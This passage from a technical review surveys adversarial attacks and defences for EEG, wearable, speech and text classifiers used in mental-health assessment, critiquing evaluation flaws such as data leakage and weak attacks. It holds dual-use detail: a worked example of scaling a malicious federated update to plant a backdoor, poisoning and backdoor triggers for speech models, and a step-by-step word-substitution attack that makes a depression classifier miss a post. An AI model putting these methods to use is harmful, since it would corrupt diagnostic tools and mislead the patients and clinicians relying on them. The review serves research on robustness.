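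Without alignment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by almost five points. With alignment, training on small perturbations raised it by 3.5 points, and only the largest perturbations lowered it. The gain may come from having only 288 training trials per network. A network trained on so few can easily memorise irrelevant details, and the perturbations make those details less reliable. Larger networks, which memorise more easily, also tended to gain most from larger perturbations.

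Alignment alone is not a defence. On a dataset with six imagined movements, it raised an ordinary EEGNet's clean accuracy from 29.5% to 32.7% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack (ε = 0.01) from 16.6% to 9.2%. ABAT raised clean accuracy to up to 42.9% and accuracy under the same attack to up to 38.2%.

The budgets with and without alignment are also not quite comparable, because the team added the perturbations after alignment. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes have signals of equal strength and a correlation of 0.95. An attacker edits the original recording, raising one voltage by 0.01 standard deviations and lowering the other by the same amount. Alignment magnifies differences between electrodes that normally agree, so each change grows to about 0.045. An attack of 0.01 on the recording could therefore do as much harm as one of 0.045 in the table. This doesn't affect the comparison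 between ABAT and ordinary training on aligned data, but ABAT's robust accuracy may not hold against someone who tampers with the recording.

These networks also classified new trials from people in their training data, whereas a diagnostic classifier has to work on people outside its training data. Chen and colleagues left that problem for later work.

### Perturbing the weights as well

In *Robust EEG-based Emotion Recognition Using an Inception and Two-sided Perturbation Model*, Sartipi and Cetin (2024) tested their defence on people left out of the network's training data. They used SEED, a public dataset in which 15 people watched film clips meant to make them happy, sad or neither. The network's input was the strength of five frequency bands at 62 electrodes. They tested it on each person after training it on the other 14.

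Their defence changes the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Each update has three stages. An FGSM or PGD attack alters the inputs, then a second calculation shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, by no more than 3% of their size. Finally, the algorithm works out a correction for the shifted network and applies it to the original weights. In the notation of the min-max objective, training now minimises

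maximum over v: E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

where v is the shift in the weights. A network that still works after such a shift doesn't depend on very exact weights. Networks of this kind tend to do better on new data, which may help with new people too.

The results were better than those of plain adversarial training:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 55% |
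| Adversarial | 88% | 81% |
| Two-sided perturbation | 93% | 91% |

But the 91% is probably too high. Under the same Euclidean limit, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 86%, and a single FGSM step lowered it to 85%. Ten steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the ten-step attack can't have been working well. Each PGD step was almost twice as large as the total change allowed, which makes a careful search difficult. The FGSM formula also moves every feature by ε, which with at least 310 features comes to more than 17ε in Euclidean distance, so the single step may have been allowed a much larger change. The results with a separate limit on each feature are a better guide, because accuracy was lower under 20 steps of PGD (81%) than under FGSM (84%), as one would expect.

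The protection was also uneven. Under the 20-step attack, the defence raised the share of neutral clips that the network recognised from 47% to 93%. It raised the share of sad clips, which probably matter most in a mental-health application, only from 67% to 74%.

### Training across many people's devices

*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) combines the same two kinds of perturbation with federated learning. In each of 100 rounds, a server sends the shared network to the devices of half the participants. Each device creates FGSM examples from its participant's own trials, shifts the weights by 1%, and corrects the network as in two-sided perturbation. The devices send back the new weights, and the server averages them.

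SAFE also adapts the network to a new person without needing their labelled data. EEGNet normally rescales its internal signals with means and standard deviations stored during training. SAFE recalculates them from each small batch of trials, using batches of eight during testing. The SAFE experiments all used Euclidean alignment.

SAFE had the highest average clean accuracy of the 15 methods tested on all five datasets, though its lead was less than one percentage point on three of them. Each test used a person whose recordings the network had never seen. The table shows what each component of SAFE contributed on a task with six imagined movements, where guessing would give about 17%. The attack columns are averages over several attacks and budgets.

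| Components | Clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 10.3% | 26.2% |
| Batch normalisation | 42.3% | 12.9% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial training | 26.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| Both | 40.7% | 25.0% | 40.1% |
| Both, plus shifted weights | 41.9% | 27.8% | 41.3% |

Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points. When the network could adapt to each person, the drop was less than two points, and shifting the weights removed most of it.

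SAFE's experiments also suggest that ABAT's gain in clean accuracy doesn't extend to people who weren't in the training data. One of the 14 methods compared with SAFE was adversarial training with FGSM on aligned data from all the training subjects, which is close to ABAT. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, it lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, by 9.6 points on the six-movement dataset and by one to three points on the other three. A diagnostic classifier has to work on new patients, so this result is more relevant to it than ABAT's own tests.

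SAFE's resistance to black-box attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Jia and colleagues call its loss of accuracy negligible, but black-box attacks also had little effect on a network with batch normalisation and no adversarial training, whose accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.9%. White-box attacks with smaller budgets cut that network's accuracy to 12.9%, so the black-box attacks had missed an existing weakness. This may be because the network's output for each trial depends on the seven others in its batch, which misleads an attacker who relies on small changes in the output. An attacker who knew this could alter all eight trials together.

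They also tested only evasion attacks. A participant who deliberately sent harmful weights to the server would pose a different threat, which adversarial training on other participants' devices has no obvious way to stop.

### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

A defence can defeat an attack without making the network safer. Gradient attacks need the loss to change smoothly as the input changes. If a defence rounds the numbers inside the network, for example, the loss changes in steps and is flat almost everywhere. The gradient is then zero, so the attacker can't use it to find harmful changes to the input. Those changes still exist, and an attacker who has another way to work out which way to change the input can still find them.

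Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, show how to check for this. They studied whether compressing EEG networks for small devices also protects the networks. They compressed them by pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, and by storing numbers with only 8 bits. Their data covered the same four imagined movements that Chen and colleagues had used.

The researchers first made sure that the attack was strong enough. They started PGD from five random points for each trial, and found in a pilot test that 10, 20 and 50 steps all reduced accuracy to the same level. For the 8-bit networks, they used a simulation that still gave usable gradients. To check for gradient masking, they also tested an 8-bit EEGNet on attacks built against the uncompressed version, which would have done much more harm than direct attacks if masking were present. Accuracy was 22.8% under these transferred attacks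 and 22.6% under direct ones, so the 8-bit network was not masking its gradients. It was also no more robust than the uncompressed network, which scored 22.8% under direct attack.

The EEGNet with 70% of its weights deleted scored 24.0% under attack, the highest of any version. But it scored only 26.0% on clean data, barely better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. Rehman and Shafique therefore counted it as a failed network rather than a robust one. Reporting only the drop in accuracy under attack could easily make such a network look robust.

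Testing with FGSM alone is riskier for a defended network than for an ordinary one. On the uncompressed EEGNet, PGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.93 points more than FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong a test. But a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to resist FGSM while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. This concern applies to methods such as the one in *Enhancing EEG Signal Classifier Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which trains on FGSM examples and on additional examples that a GAN generates from them.

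Even PGD can miss a weakness if it targets the wrong part of the system. In Mohammadi and Zarei's seizure tests, the attack on EEGWaveNet targeted the average probability of its five networks rather than their majority vote. An adaptive attack would target the vote by trying to change the three networks' answers nearest to the threshold. An adaptive attack on ABAT would alter the recording before alignment, and one on SAFE would alter the whole batch. Neither paper reports such a test.

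### An accuracy of 99.97% under attack

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report much higher robust accuracy than any of these studies. They converted EEG into spectrogram images and designed a small convolutional network to classify them. Their results under FGSM on four imagined movements were as follows:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.5 |
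|---|---|---|---|
| SleepEEGNet | 24.9% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| EEGNet | 42.4% | 50.8% | 31.4% |
| DeepConvNet | 47.7% | 99.4% | 90.5% |
| Their network | 88.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The average of 99.97% for their own network includes a third perturbation budget, 0.3. Worryingly, all four networks did better under the weakest attack than on clean data. DeepConvNet's accuracy rose from 48% to 99%, which means the attack's perturbations revealed the correct labels.

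FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, so a network that trains on FGSM examples can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation and ignore the EEG. A classifier can similarly read the diagnosis from a connectome after an enhancement attack. The perturbation budgets were also very large. Pixels ranged from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.5 each could change by half the full range. PGD would have been a useful check. The paper describes it as one of the two attacks used but reports results only for FGSM.

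Leakage may have helped too. The final classifier averages ten networks, each trained on all but a different tenth of the data. If the test trials came from that same data, each one was in the training set of nine of the ten networks.

Chowdhury and Hossain concede that their results "may appear unusually strong". They attribute this to the spectrograms, the consistent training and the averaging of ten networks, and they leave black-box attacks and dedicated defences to future work. They also report a more believable test, in which FGSM lowered their network's accuracy from 88.2% to 73.0% and the other three networks' accuracy to less than 7%. If that result holds under PGD, the design may well have some natural resistance. But they don't state the budget for this test, so nobody can compare the result with other studies.

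### Why the test people must be new

Chowdhury and Hossain trained on 90% of each participant's data and tested on the other 10%. This is acceptable for a brain-computer interface, because the user can calibrate it first, though testing on a separate session would be stricter. It is a serious mistake for diagnosis, because everyone has a recognisable EEG and all of a patient's trials have the same label, so a network can output the correct diagnosis just by recognising the patient.

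In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), networks scored very high on held-back samples from people in the training data, but no better than chance on new people. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that trials recorded close together also share slow drifts and changes in electrode contact, so even one person's trials need to be divided by session or block, not at random. *The role of data partitioning* (2025) compared more than 100,000 trained models and recommends dividing the data by person, except where within-person tests are acceptable.

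Leakage inflates robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. Adversarial training protects a small region around each training trial. A test trial that is nearly a copy of a training trial falls inside one of these regions, but a trial from a new person may not.

### What researchers have tried on psychiatric EEG

Nobody appears to have published an adversarially trained EEG classifier for depression, schizophrenia or ADHD and reported its accuracy under attack. Chowdhury and Hossain come close. Their second dataset contains recordings from 15 people with depression who received magnetic brain stimulation, and the task was to predict whose depression score would fall by at least half. But the paper gives no separate result for these patients, and its network has four outputs, which fits the four movements but not a yes-or-no prediction.

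Other work on depression uses the word "adversarial" for methods that don't involve training on attacks. *A Domain Adversarial Learning Framework for Major Depression Disorder Diagnosis* describes a model that learns to ignore differences between people. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine* describes networks that generate artificial EEG from depressed patients, and another, NSSI-Net, that detects depression with self-injury in adolescents.

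Epilepsy research has gone further with adversarial training. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which it raised both the accuracy and the robustness of seizure classifiers on two public datasets, although it was meant to address individual differences and a shortage of data. *Combining data augmentation and deep learning for improved epilepsy detection* also trains on a mix of attacked and ordinary recordings. Emotion recognition is probably the tested task closest to psychiatry, but healthy people's reactions to films are very different from a lasting disorder.

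The public depression datasets may be too small to measure how much a defence reduces accuracy. In one with 53 people, a five-point drop means fewer than three extra wrong diagnoses, which could easily be due to chance. *Modern Methods of Diagnostics and Treatment of Neurodegenerative Diseases and Depression* warns that reported accuracies above 90% may also reflect limited test data. A convincing study would need to test on several hundred patients who were not in the training data.

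Developers may be using different models by the time such a study exists. Many now start from an EEG foundation model, a large network trained on recordings from many sources, and adapt it to their own task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests six of these models on disturbed recordings, but all six were trained only on clean data.

In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked private classifiers built on public models of this kind. The attacker needs the public model and a few labelled recordings for the same task, but never queries the private classifier. The attack calculates the public model's average response to each class, then alters a recording so that the model's response moves away from the average for the correct class. The altered recordings often fooled the private classifiers, even after their developers had retrained the whole network. If a hospital adapts a public model to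 diagnose depression, its classifier could therefore inherit the public model's weaknesses, even if the hospital keeps the classifier secret.

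## Stress detection from wearables and depression detection from speech

Wristbands and microphones cost much less than EEG equipment, and people use them at home unsupervised. A company that trains a stress or depression detector on its customers' recordings therefore has little control over its training data. *Trustworthy Stress Detection in Consumer Wearables* (2026) examines what happens to a stress detector when part of its training data is malicious.

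### Poisoned stress data

The study uses two public datasets, WESAD and DEAP. *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection* (2024) describes WESAD as containing about 36 minutes of laboratory data from each of 15 healthy people, 12 of them men. Devices on the wrist and chest recorded signals such as pulse, sweating and movement while the participants were calm, amused or stressed. About 30% of the data comes from the stressful part. DEAP contains bodily signals from people watching music videos. Neither dataset was collected from psychiatric patients, and the few minutes of stress recorded in WESAD do not amount to a disorder.

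The researchers cut the recordings into short windows and trained conventional models (logistic regression, an SVM and a random forest) to recognise stress in each one. Their attacker altered some training windows or added malicious ones. When 40% of the training data was contaminated, stress recall fell below 0.50, so the models missed more than half of the stressful windows.

Their macro-F1 score fell by up to 30%. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Much of the damage would not show up in plain accuracy. On WESAD, a model that never reported stress would still be about 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41.

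A contamination rate of 40% is high. In WESAD it amounts to the data of six of the 15 participants, whereas some of the EEG backdoors needed only 5% of the trials, and flipping 5% of the labels severely impaired one EEG network. To poison 40% of the data of an app with 10,000 genuine users, an outsider would have to sign up 6,667 fake users, which someone would probably notice. Targeting only the stress class takes less poisoned data, because 40% of WESAD's stress windows make up only 12% of the dataset.

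Ordinary mistakes may be a more likely cause of such high contamination than an attack. If an app learns from users who tap a button when they feel stressed, many of the labels will be wrong even without an attacker. But random errors usually do less harm than errors an attacker has chosen, so the study's figures don't show how accurate a detector would be if its users labelled their stress carelessly.

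### Filtering and synthetic replacements

The study's defence first removes outliers, the training windows that look least like the others. It then trains a CTGAN, a type of GAN that generates table rows, to produce artificial stress windows that replace the lost ones. Finally, it retrains the detector on the repaired data. The researchers also designed a new network, FG-DualNet, which learns how much weight to give each feature.

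Together, the network and the repair kept recall up to 20 to 25 percentage points higher under severe poisoning. If recall had fallen to 0.48, for example, a gain of this size would raise it to about 0.70, and the detector would still miss three in ten stressful windows. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

The synthetic windows balance the classes, which counteracts a model's tendency to predict "not stressed" when it has been trained on very few examples of stress. They can't restore information that the filter has removed, because the CTGAN learns only from the remaining windows. If poisoned windows get past the filter, the CTGAN will learn to imitate those as well.

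A skilled attacker can get past an outlier filter without much difficulty. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested one on 5,000 photographs, 2,000 of them poisoned with small, carefully calculated changes. The filter removed the 500 most unusual images, of which 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 expected from random removal. After it had removed 1,000 images, 38% of the remainder was still poisoned, only slightly less than the original 40%. Cruder poison, such as impossible pulse rates, should be much easier to find.

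A filter meant to remove poisoned data can also remove data from genuine patients. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested a poisoning defence called EPIc on image datasets with some rare groups. EPIc removed almost all the poisoned images, but it also removed legitimate images from the rare groups far more often than from the common ones. Accuracy on the worst-affected group was as much as 40 points lower than with methods designed to protect such groups, and this gap was hard to detect from overall accuracy.

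Someone who takes a beta blocker may have a slow pulse under stress, and someone with panic disorder may have a racing pulse while sitting still. A filter could flag either pulse as tampering. If it deletes these people's data and the CTGAN fills the gap with typical windows, the detector will work worse for the people who may need it most. This problem would not show up in tests on WESAD, because all its participants were healthy. A clinic could ask the patient about a suspicious recording before deleting it, but an app maker usually can't.

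### False readings from a trained detector

An attacker can also falsify the readings on their way from the sensor, without touching the training data. In *DSTAN-Med*, Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026) trained a network to detect four kinds of false reading: a sudden spike, a frozen value, a slow drift and a constant offset. On three datasets, including WESAD, its sensitivity (the share of attacks it detected) averaged 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points higher than that of TranAD, the strongest comparable network. Small changes are probably the hardest to detect, because a healthy person's pulse and sweating vary a lot anyway. Existing clinical alarms, which go off when a reading crosses a threshold, detect fewer than half of the mildest attacks.

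Hasan and colleagues' system also discards alarms when the readings are within normal physiological limits. This raised precision by three or four points on their datasets and reduced sensitivity very little. However, an attacker who wants a stressed person to look calm would choose normal readings anyway, and Hasan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the limits.

Calculated attacks can be far more damaging, at least on stored data. In their review of 127 papers, *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues (2026) cite a network that recognised physical activities from motion sensors. FGSM lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4%. The network was not used to assess mental health, but activity is among the most common inputs in wearable studies of depression. An attack made for one sensor worked on another between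 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the type of sensor and its position on the body.

They found no physical test of such an attack on a wearable motion sensor. A person who wants a record that shows less stress has less need for such an attack, since they can have someone calmer wear the wristband.

### How one participant can corrupt a federated model

Voice recordings and heart data are personal, which is a good reason to use federated learning, where the data stays on each user's device. But the server then can't check the data. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reports that model poisoning, in which a participant tampers with the model's parameters directly, is a more serious threat to federated learning than data poisoning.

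*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) shows why. In the simplest form of federated learning, n participants each send back an updated copy of the shared model G, and the server takes the average. Suppose the attacker has built a model X that contains a backdoor. Sending X itself achieves little, because averaging divides the change by n. The attacker therefore multiplies the change by n beforehand and sends

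L = G + n · (X − G)

Late in training, the honest participants' copies are almost the same as G, so the average is close to X. Suppose eight hospitals share a model in which one weight is 0.20, and the attacker wants it to be 0.50. Seven hospitals send 0.20 and the attacker sends 0.20 + 8 × 0.30 = 2.60. The average is (7 × 0.20 + 2.60) / 8 = 0.50. A single round is enough, and an attacker who doesn't know n can raise the multiplier a little each round until the backdoor works.

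The simplest defence is norm bounding, which limits the size of each update. If no hospital in the example could change the weight by more than 0.30, the attacker could send at most 0.50, and the average would be about 0.24. The attacker could try again in the next round, but by then the honest hospitals' updates would be moving the weight back.

The server can also replace the average with a rule that is less affected by extreme values. One such rule is to take the median, which is still 0.20 for the eight weights. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. A third rule, Krum, compares whole updates. It adds up the distances from each update to the n − f − 2 most similar ones, where n is the number of participants and f is the number assumed to be dishonest, and keeps the updates with the smallest totals.

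These rules work less well when only a few hospitals take part. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test them on 20 to 100 simulated participants. (A "Byzantine" participant may send anything.) With three hospitals, one of them dishonest, Krum's formula gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, so Krum has nothing to compare. Many systems also give larger hospitals more weight, so the share of the data matters more than the number of hospitals. A hospital with more than half of the patients could control even a weighted median by itself.

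Excluding a large hospital also means that the model loses the hospital's honest data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* therefore separates this loss from the harm done by the attack. Smaller federations also need a realistic estimate of how many participants might be dishonest. One dishonest participant is enough for a backdoor, but *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) allows for a larger share, which is the safer assumption for an app that anyone can join.

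### A federated model of depressed speech

In *Privacy-preserving Speech-based Depression Diagnosis via Federated Learning*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2022) applied several of these defences to a small convolutional network that classified 15-second pieces of speech for depression. They used DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews in which an animated character questioned 189 people, 56 of whom were classed as depressed. In the hardest setting, each of 189 simulated devices held one person's recordings, and about half the devices took part in each training round.

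One of their defences was differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise can also weaken a malicious update. Each device can add the noise before sending its update, or the server can add it to the combined result. The table shows the drawbacks of each defence.

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data on one server | 96.8% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
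| Federated, 189 devices, no defence | 85.3% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| Limit on update size | 85.2% | 77.9% | 71.2% |
| Noise added by each device | 81.8% | 72.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with less noise in the last layers | 84.6% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Noise added by the server | 84.0% | 76.5% | 67.7% |
| Median | 85.7% | 78.9% | 71.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.9% | 78.4% | 69.0% |
| Krum | 84.5% | 77.4% | 68.6% |

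Moving to separate devices lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, far more than any of the defences did. But all the defences lowered recall, by between 3 and 11 points, so the model missed more depressed people. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum also raised precision, which suggests that the model had become less likely to predict depression. This may be because 133 of the 189 devices belonged to people without depression, so a rule that favours typical updates would favour theirs.

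Cui and colleagues didn't attack the model, so the table shows the downside of each defence but not whether the defence works. The evaluation of SAFE, the federated method for EEG, has the same limitation.

Their term "secure aggregation" can also be misleading. They use it for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, all of which require the server to read every update. In cryptography, it usually means that participants disguise their updates so that the server can't read them individually and learns only the total. For example, one device might add 5 to its number and another subtract 5 from its own, so the changes cancel in the sum.

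Cryptographic aggregation protects privacy, since an individual update can reveal something about a person's recordings, but it also hides malicious updates from inspection. In a round with 94 devices, an attacker would have to multiply the change by 94, and a server that could see the update would easily notice. With cryptographic aggregation, the server sees only the total and can't calculate a median or run Krum without additional techniques. A developer therefore has to decide whether the greater risk is the server learning about participants from their updates or a participant sending a malicious update.

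### Recognising the speaker

Accuracy on new patients would probably be much lower than the table shows. Cui's team put 80% of each person's recording in the training set and the other 20% in the test set. Each participant gave only one interview, and the same voices were in both sets, so the network could score well just by recognising them. EEG studies have the same kind of leakage.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured this effect on the same interviews. They made two training sets of 5,117 speech segments each, one with other segments from the 38 people in the test set and one without. Wav2Vec, a large speech network adapted to the task, was 97.65% accurate when trained on the first set and 58.74% accurate when trained on the second. Always answering "not depressed" would be correct for about 70% of the full group of 189 people.

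With the first training set, the speaker could also be identified from the network's internal features 91% of the time, compared with less than 3% by guessing. Domain-adversarial training, which is meant to make a model ignore the speaker, raised accuracy on new speakers only to 62.36%. It worked far better on the Italian interviews described earlier, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the data and the model.

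DAIC-WOZ has other weaknesses. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) notes that the dataset's labels come from the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9, so they are screening scores, not diagnoses. After removing ten faulty sessions and keeping speakers separate, that study had 45 sessions left for testing, 14 of them with depressed participants. One extra mistake lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, which is as much as several of the defences in the table appeared to lower it.

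### Noise in emotional speech

In *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018) presented what they described as the first black-box attack on models that recognise emotion in speech. They added recorded noise from a café, a meeting and a station to two speech datasets, at a level based on the background noise already present. At the highest noise level, the error rate in telling positive from negative emotions rose from 32% to 57% on one dataset and from 44% to 67% on the other. More than 90% of the altered clips were indistinguishable from the originals to five listeners.

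This method doesn't depend on the model, so it is closer to a test of noisy recordings than to FGSM. In their early version of adversarial training, they mixed noisy clips into the training data but didn't make new attacks against the model as it learned. The error rate fell as the share of noisy clips rose. Adding random noise to the training data instead helped much less.

A GAN that cleaned each clip before the model classified it gave the best results, with error rates of 35% to 38% on the first dataset and 46% to 49% on the second. But the comparison is not very reliable, because the same café noise caused 57% errors on the first dataset in one test and 69% in the test of the GAN, although both figures are supposed to be the maximum. The GAN was also trained on the same three noises it later had to remove. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that both defences require advance knowledge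 of the attack.

### Calculated attacks on voices

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) tested emotion recognition against much stronger attacks. In *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, they tried seven attacks on recordings of actors speaking German, Italian and English. The network chose among five emotions and was 87% to 91% accurate on unaltered clips. The strongest attack, which makes large changes to a few points at a time, reduced accuracy to 1% to 2%. Even FGSM reduced it to about 10% on the German clips.

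One black-box attack needed only the network's final predictions. It was about as effective as most of the white-box attacks on German and Italian speech, but considerably weaker on English. Results differed little between male and female voices.

The attacks altered spectrograms, which the team converted back into audio. Listeners could usually tell something was wrong because the clip had become quieter. A clinician listening to the recording might notice this, but nobody listens to the recordings in an automatic screening service. The clean accuracies may be too high because the same actors could appear in the training and test data, and the team seems to have made pitch-shifted copies of the clips before dividing them.

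*Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Automatic Pathological Speech Detection Approaches* (Amiri and Kodrasi, 2024) came closer to medical diagnosis by attacking two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from speech, using Spanish recordings of 50 patients and 50 healthy people. Parkinson's is a neurological disease, but slow speech and frequent pauses are also among the signs that depression models use. This time the networks were tested on speakers they had not been trained on, and their accuracy was a more believable 77% and 83%.

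They altered the sound wave itself with ten steps of PGD, and expressed the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(size of the speech / size of the perturbation)

A perturbation 60 decibels quieter than the speech, with a thousandth of its amplitude, was enough to push both networks below the 50% expected from guessing. Four standard measures of sound quality indicated that nobody would hear the change, though the researchers didn't test this with listeners. Each result combines all of a person's speech, about 55 seconds on average, so the attack changed overall diagnoses, not just the classifications of short segments.

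The perturbations were strongest at high frequencies, where speech carries less information. An ordinary telephone line removes most sound above about 3,400 hertz, so a detector that works over the phone might be harder to attack this way. An attacker who knew that could restrict the perturbations to lower frequencies.

Adversarial training at 60 decibels lowered the smaller network's accuracy on clean speech and raised its accuracy under attack, which still remained very low. Training the larger network this way needed more computing power than the team had. Training on background noise was no better. Depending on the type of noise, the network was 65% to 71% accurate on noisy speech but only 0.2% to 3.4% accurate once the attack was added.

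Amiri and Kodrasi suggest that wrong labels, networks that are too small and a shortage of data may explain the failure. At least two of these also apply to depression detection, since DAIC-WOZ takes its labels from questionnaires and has only 189 speakers. Facchinetti and colleagues describe a more encouraging study of emotional speech, in which ordinary adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered recordings, and a variant that compared altered clips with their originals gave better protection. However, the study's attacks used FGSM, not PGD.

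### Backdoors and artificial voices

The newest attack on speech emotion recognition is a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) used a text-to-speech program to make a short, quiet piece of speech as the trigger, added it near the end of some training clips, and labelled those clips "angry". They tested the attack on four speech networks, including Wav2Vec, and four datasets in different languages.

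They say in their summary that low poisoning ratios are enough, but their main results come from poisoning 60% of the training clips. At that level, the trigger produced the answer "angry" 96% of the time on the Arabic dataset, 53% on the Mandarin one, and near 80% on the other two. Wav2Vec reached about 80% on the English recordings when 40% of the clips were poisoned. An attacker who controls that much of a dataset has little need for a subtle attack. Across all the networks and datasets, average accuracy on clean clips fell only from 87.0% to 84.6% at ratios up to 60%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor.

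One result also suggests that the backdoor was less precise than intended and caused several kinds of error besides the chosen one. On the French dataset, Wav2Vec classified only about 2% of the clips with the trigger correctly, averaged over seven emotions. If it had answered "angry" every time, the average would have been 14%, because it would have been right about all the angry clips.

Huang and colleagues argue that text-to-speech makes poisoning much easier, because an attacker can produce any number of clips without recording anybody. That is plausible for a service that collects voices over the internet. An attacker would have to add 667 artificial clips to 1,000 genuine ones to make up 40% of the dataset, which takes little effort if nobody checks who is speaking. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, though, because their experiments added the trigger to existing recordings.

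None of these attacks targeted a depression detector, and published attacks on depression models that use speech seem to be very rare. Speech generators may soon give people who want to sound healthy an easier method than PGD. *DepFlow* (2026) describes one designed to change how depressed a voice sounds while keeping the words and the speaker's identity the same. It produces five versions of each sentence, from healthy to severely depressed.

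The program's developers built it to create better training data, but someone could use a similar program to disguise their voice in an automated telephone assessment. Adversarial training would offer little protection, because it prepares a model for small changes to a recording, and in this case the whole recording would be new.

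## Text classifiers for depression and suicide risk

People can disguise their writing more easily than their voice, because they can revise a post as often as they like before anyone reads it. They need no equipment and no access to a hospital's files. But calculating the best change is harder for text than for voice, because a writer has to use words that exist.

Many text classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on a relative such as RoBERTa. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of several hundred numbers for each one, called its embedding. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which way to move an embedding to mislead the classifier, but the new position almost never corresponds to a real word that the attacker could type.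 For this reason, according to *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, research on text has concentrated on changes that preserve a passage's meaning.

*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for such attacks, divides each one into a goal, constraints, a transformation and a search method. The goal might be to change a classifier's output from "depressed" to "not depressed", and the constraints might require correct grammar and a similar meaning. The transformation proposes changes to the text, and the search method chooses among them. The perturbation budget is usually a number of words. For example, one of the attacks in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) could replace at most 20 words.

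The simplest transformation is a misspelling. People understand most misspelled words, but BERT may split an unfamiliar spelling into pieces that rarely occurred together in its training data. A spelling checker can correct many misspellings before the text reaches the classifier, but it can't undo synonym substitutions or rewritten passages.

### A word-substitution attack step by step

TextFooler, a well-known attack of this type, needs only the model's output. Suppose a classifier gives this invented post a probability of depression of 0.81: "I feel tired and hopeless, and I barely talk to my friends anymore." With probabilities that are also invented, a simplified version of the attack would go as follows:

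1. **Rank the words.** The attacker deletes each of the 13 words in turn and sends the rest to the model. Without "hopeless" the probability is 0.58, without "tired" 0.70, and without "barely" 0.75. The other words hardly matter.
2. **Find substitutes.** The attacker starts with "hopeless" and looks up words with similar embeddings: "desperate", "despairing", "pessimistic" and "hopeful". The last one is on the list because people use it in the same kinds of sentence.
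3. **Check the meaning.** A second program scores how similar each new sentence is to the original. It rejects "hopeful".
4. **Query the model.** The probability is 0.80 with "desperate", 0.77 with "despairing" and 0.60 with "pessimistic", so the attacker keeps "pessimistic".
5. **Move to the next word.** For "tired", the attacker tries "exhausted" (0.65), "weary" (0.56) and "sleepy" (0.46). The last result is below 0.5, so the attack stops.

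The post now reads "I feel sleepy and pessimistic, and I barely talk to my friends anymore." The attacker has changed two words and sent the model 20 queries, including one for the original post. An app that displayed only "at risk" or "not at risk" would make this much harder, because deleting a single word would rarely change the answer, so the attacker couldn't rank the words. The attacker would then have to practise on a substitute model.

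These attacks often succeed on general tasks such as sorting news or film reviews. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) cites methods that work on more than 80% of sentences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports success rates of 30% to 78% against widely used public models.

### When a new word changes the diagnosis

Those success rates include every changed answer as an error, but a changed answer is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and asked people to judge individual substitutions. From these judgements, the researchers estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning of the text. Training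 on similar substitutions and adding a processing step reduced the success rates of the best attacks to below 5%.

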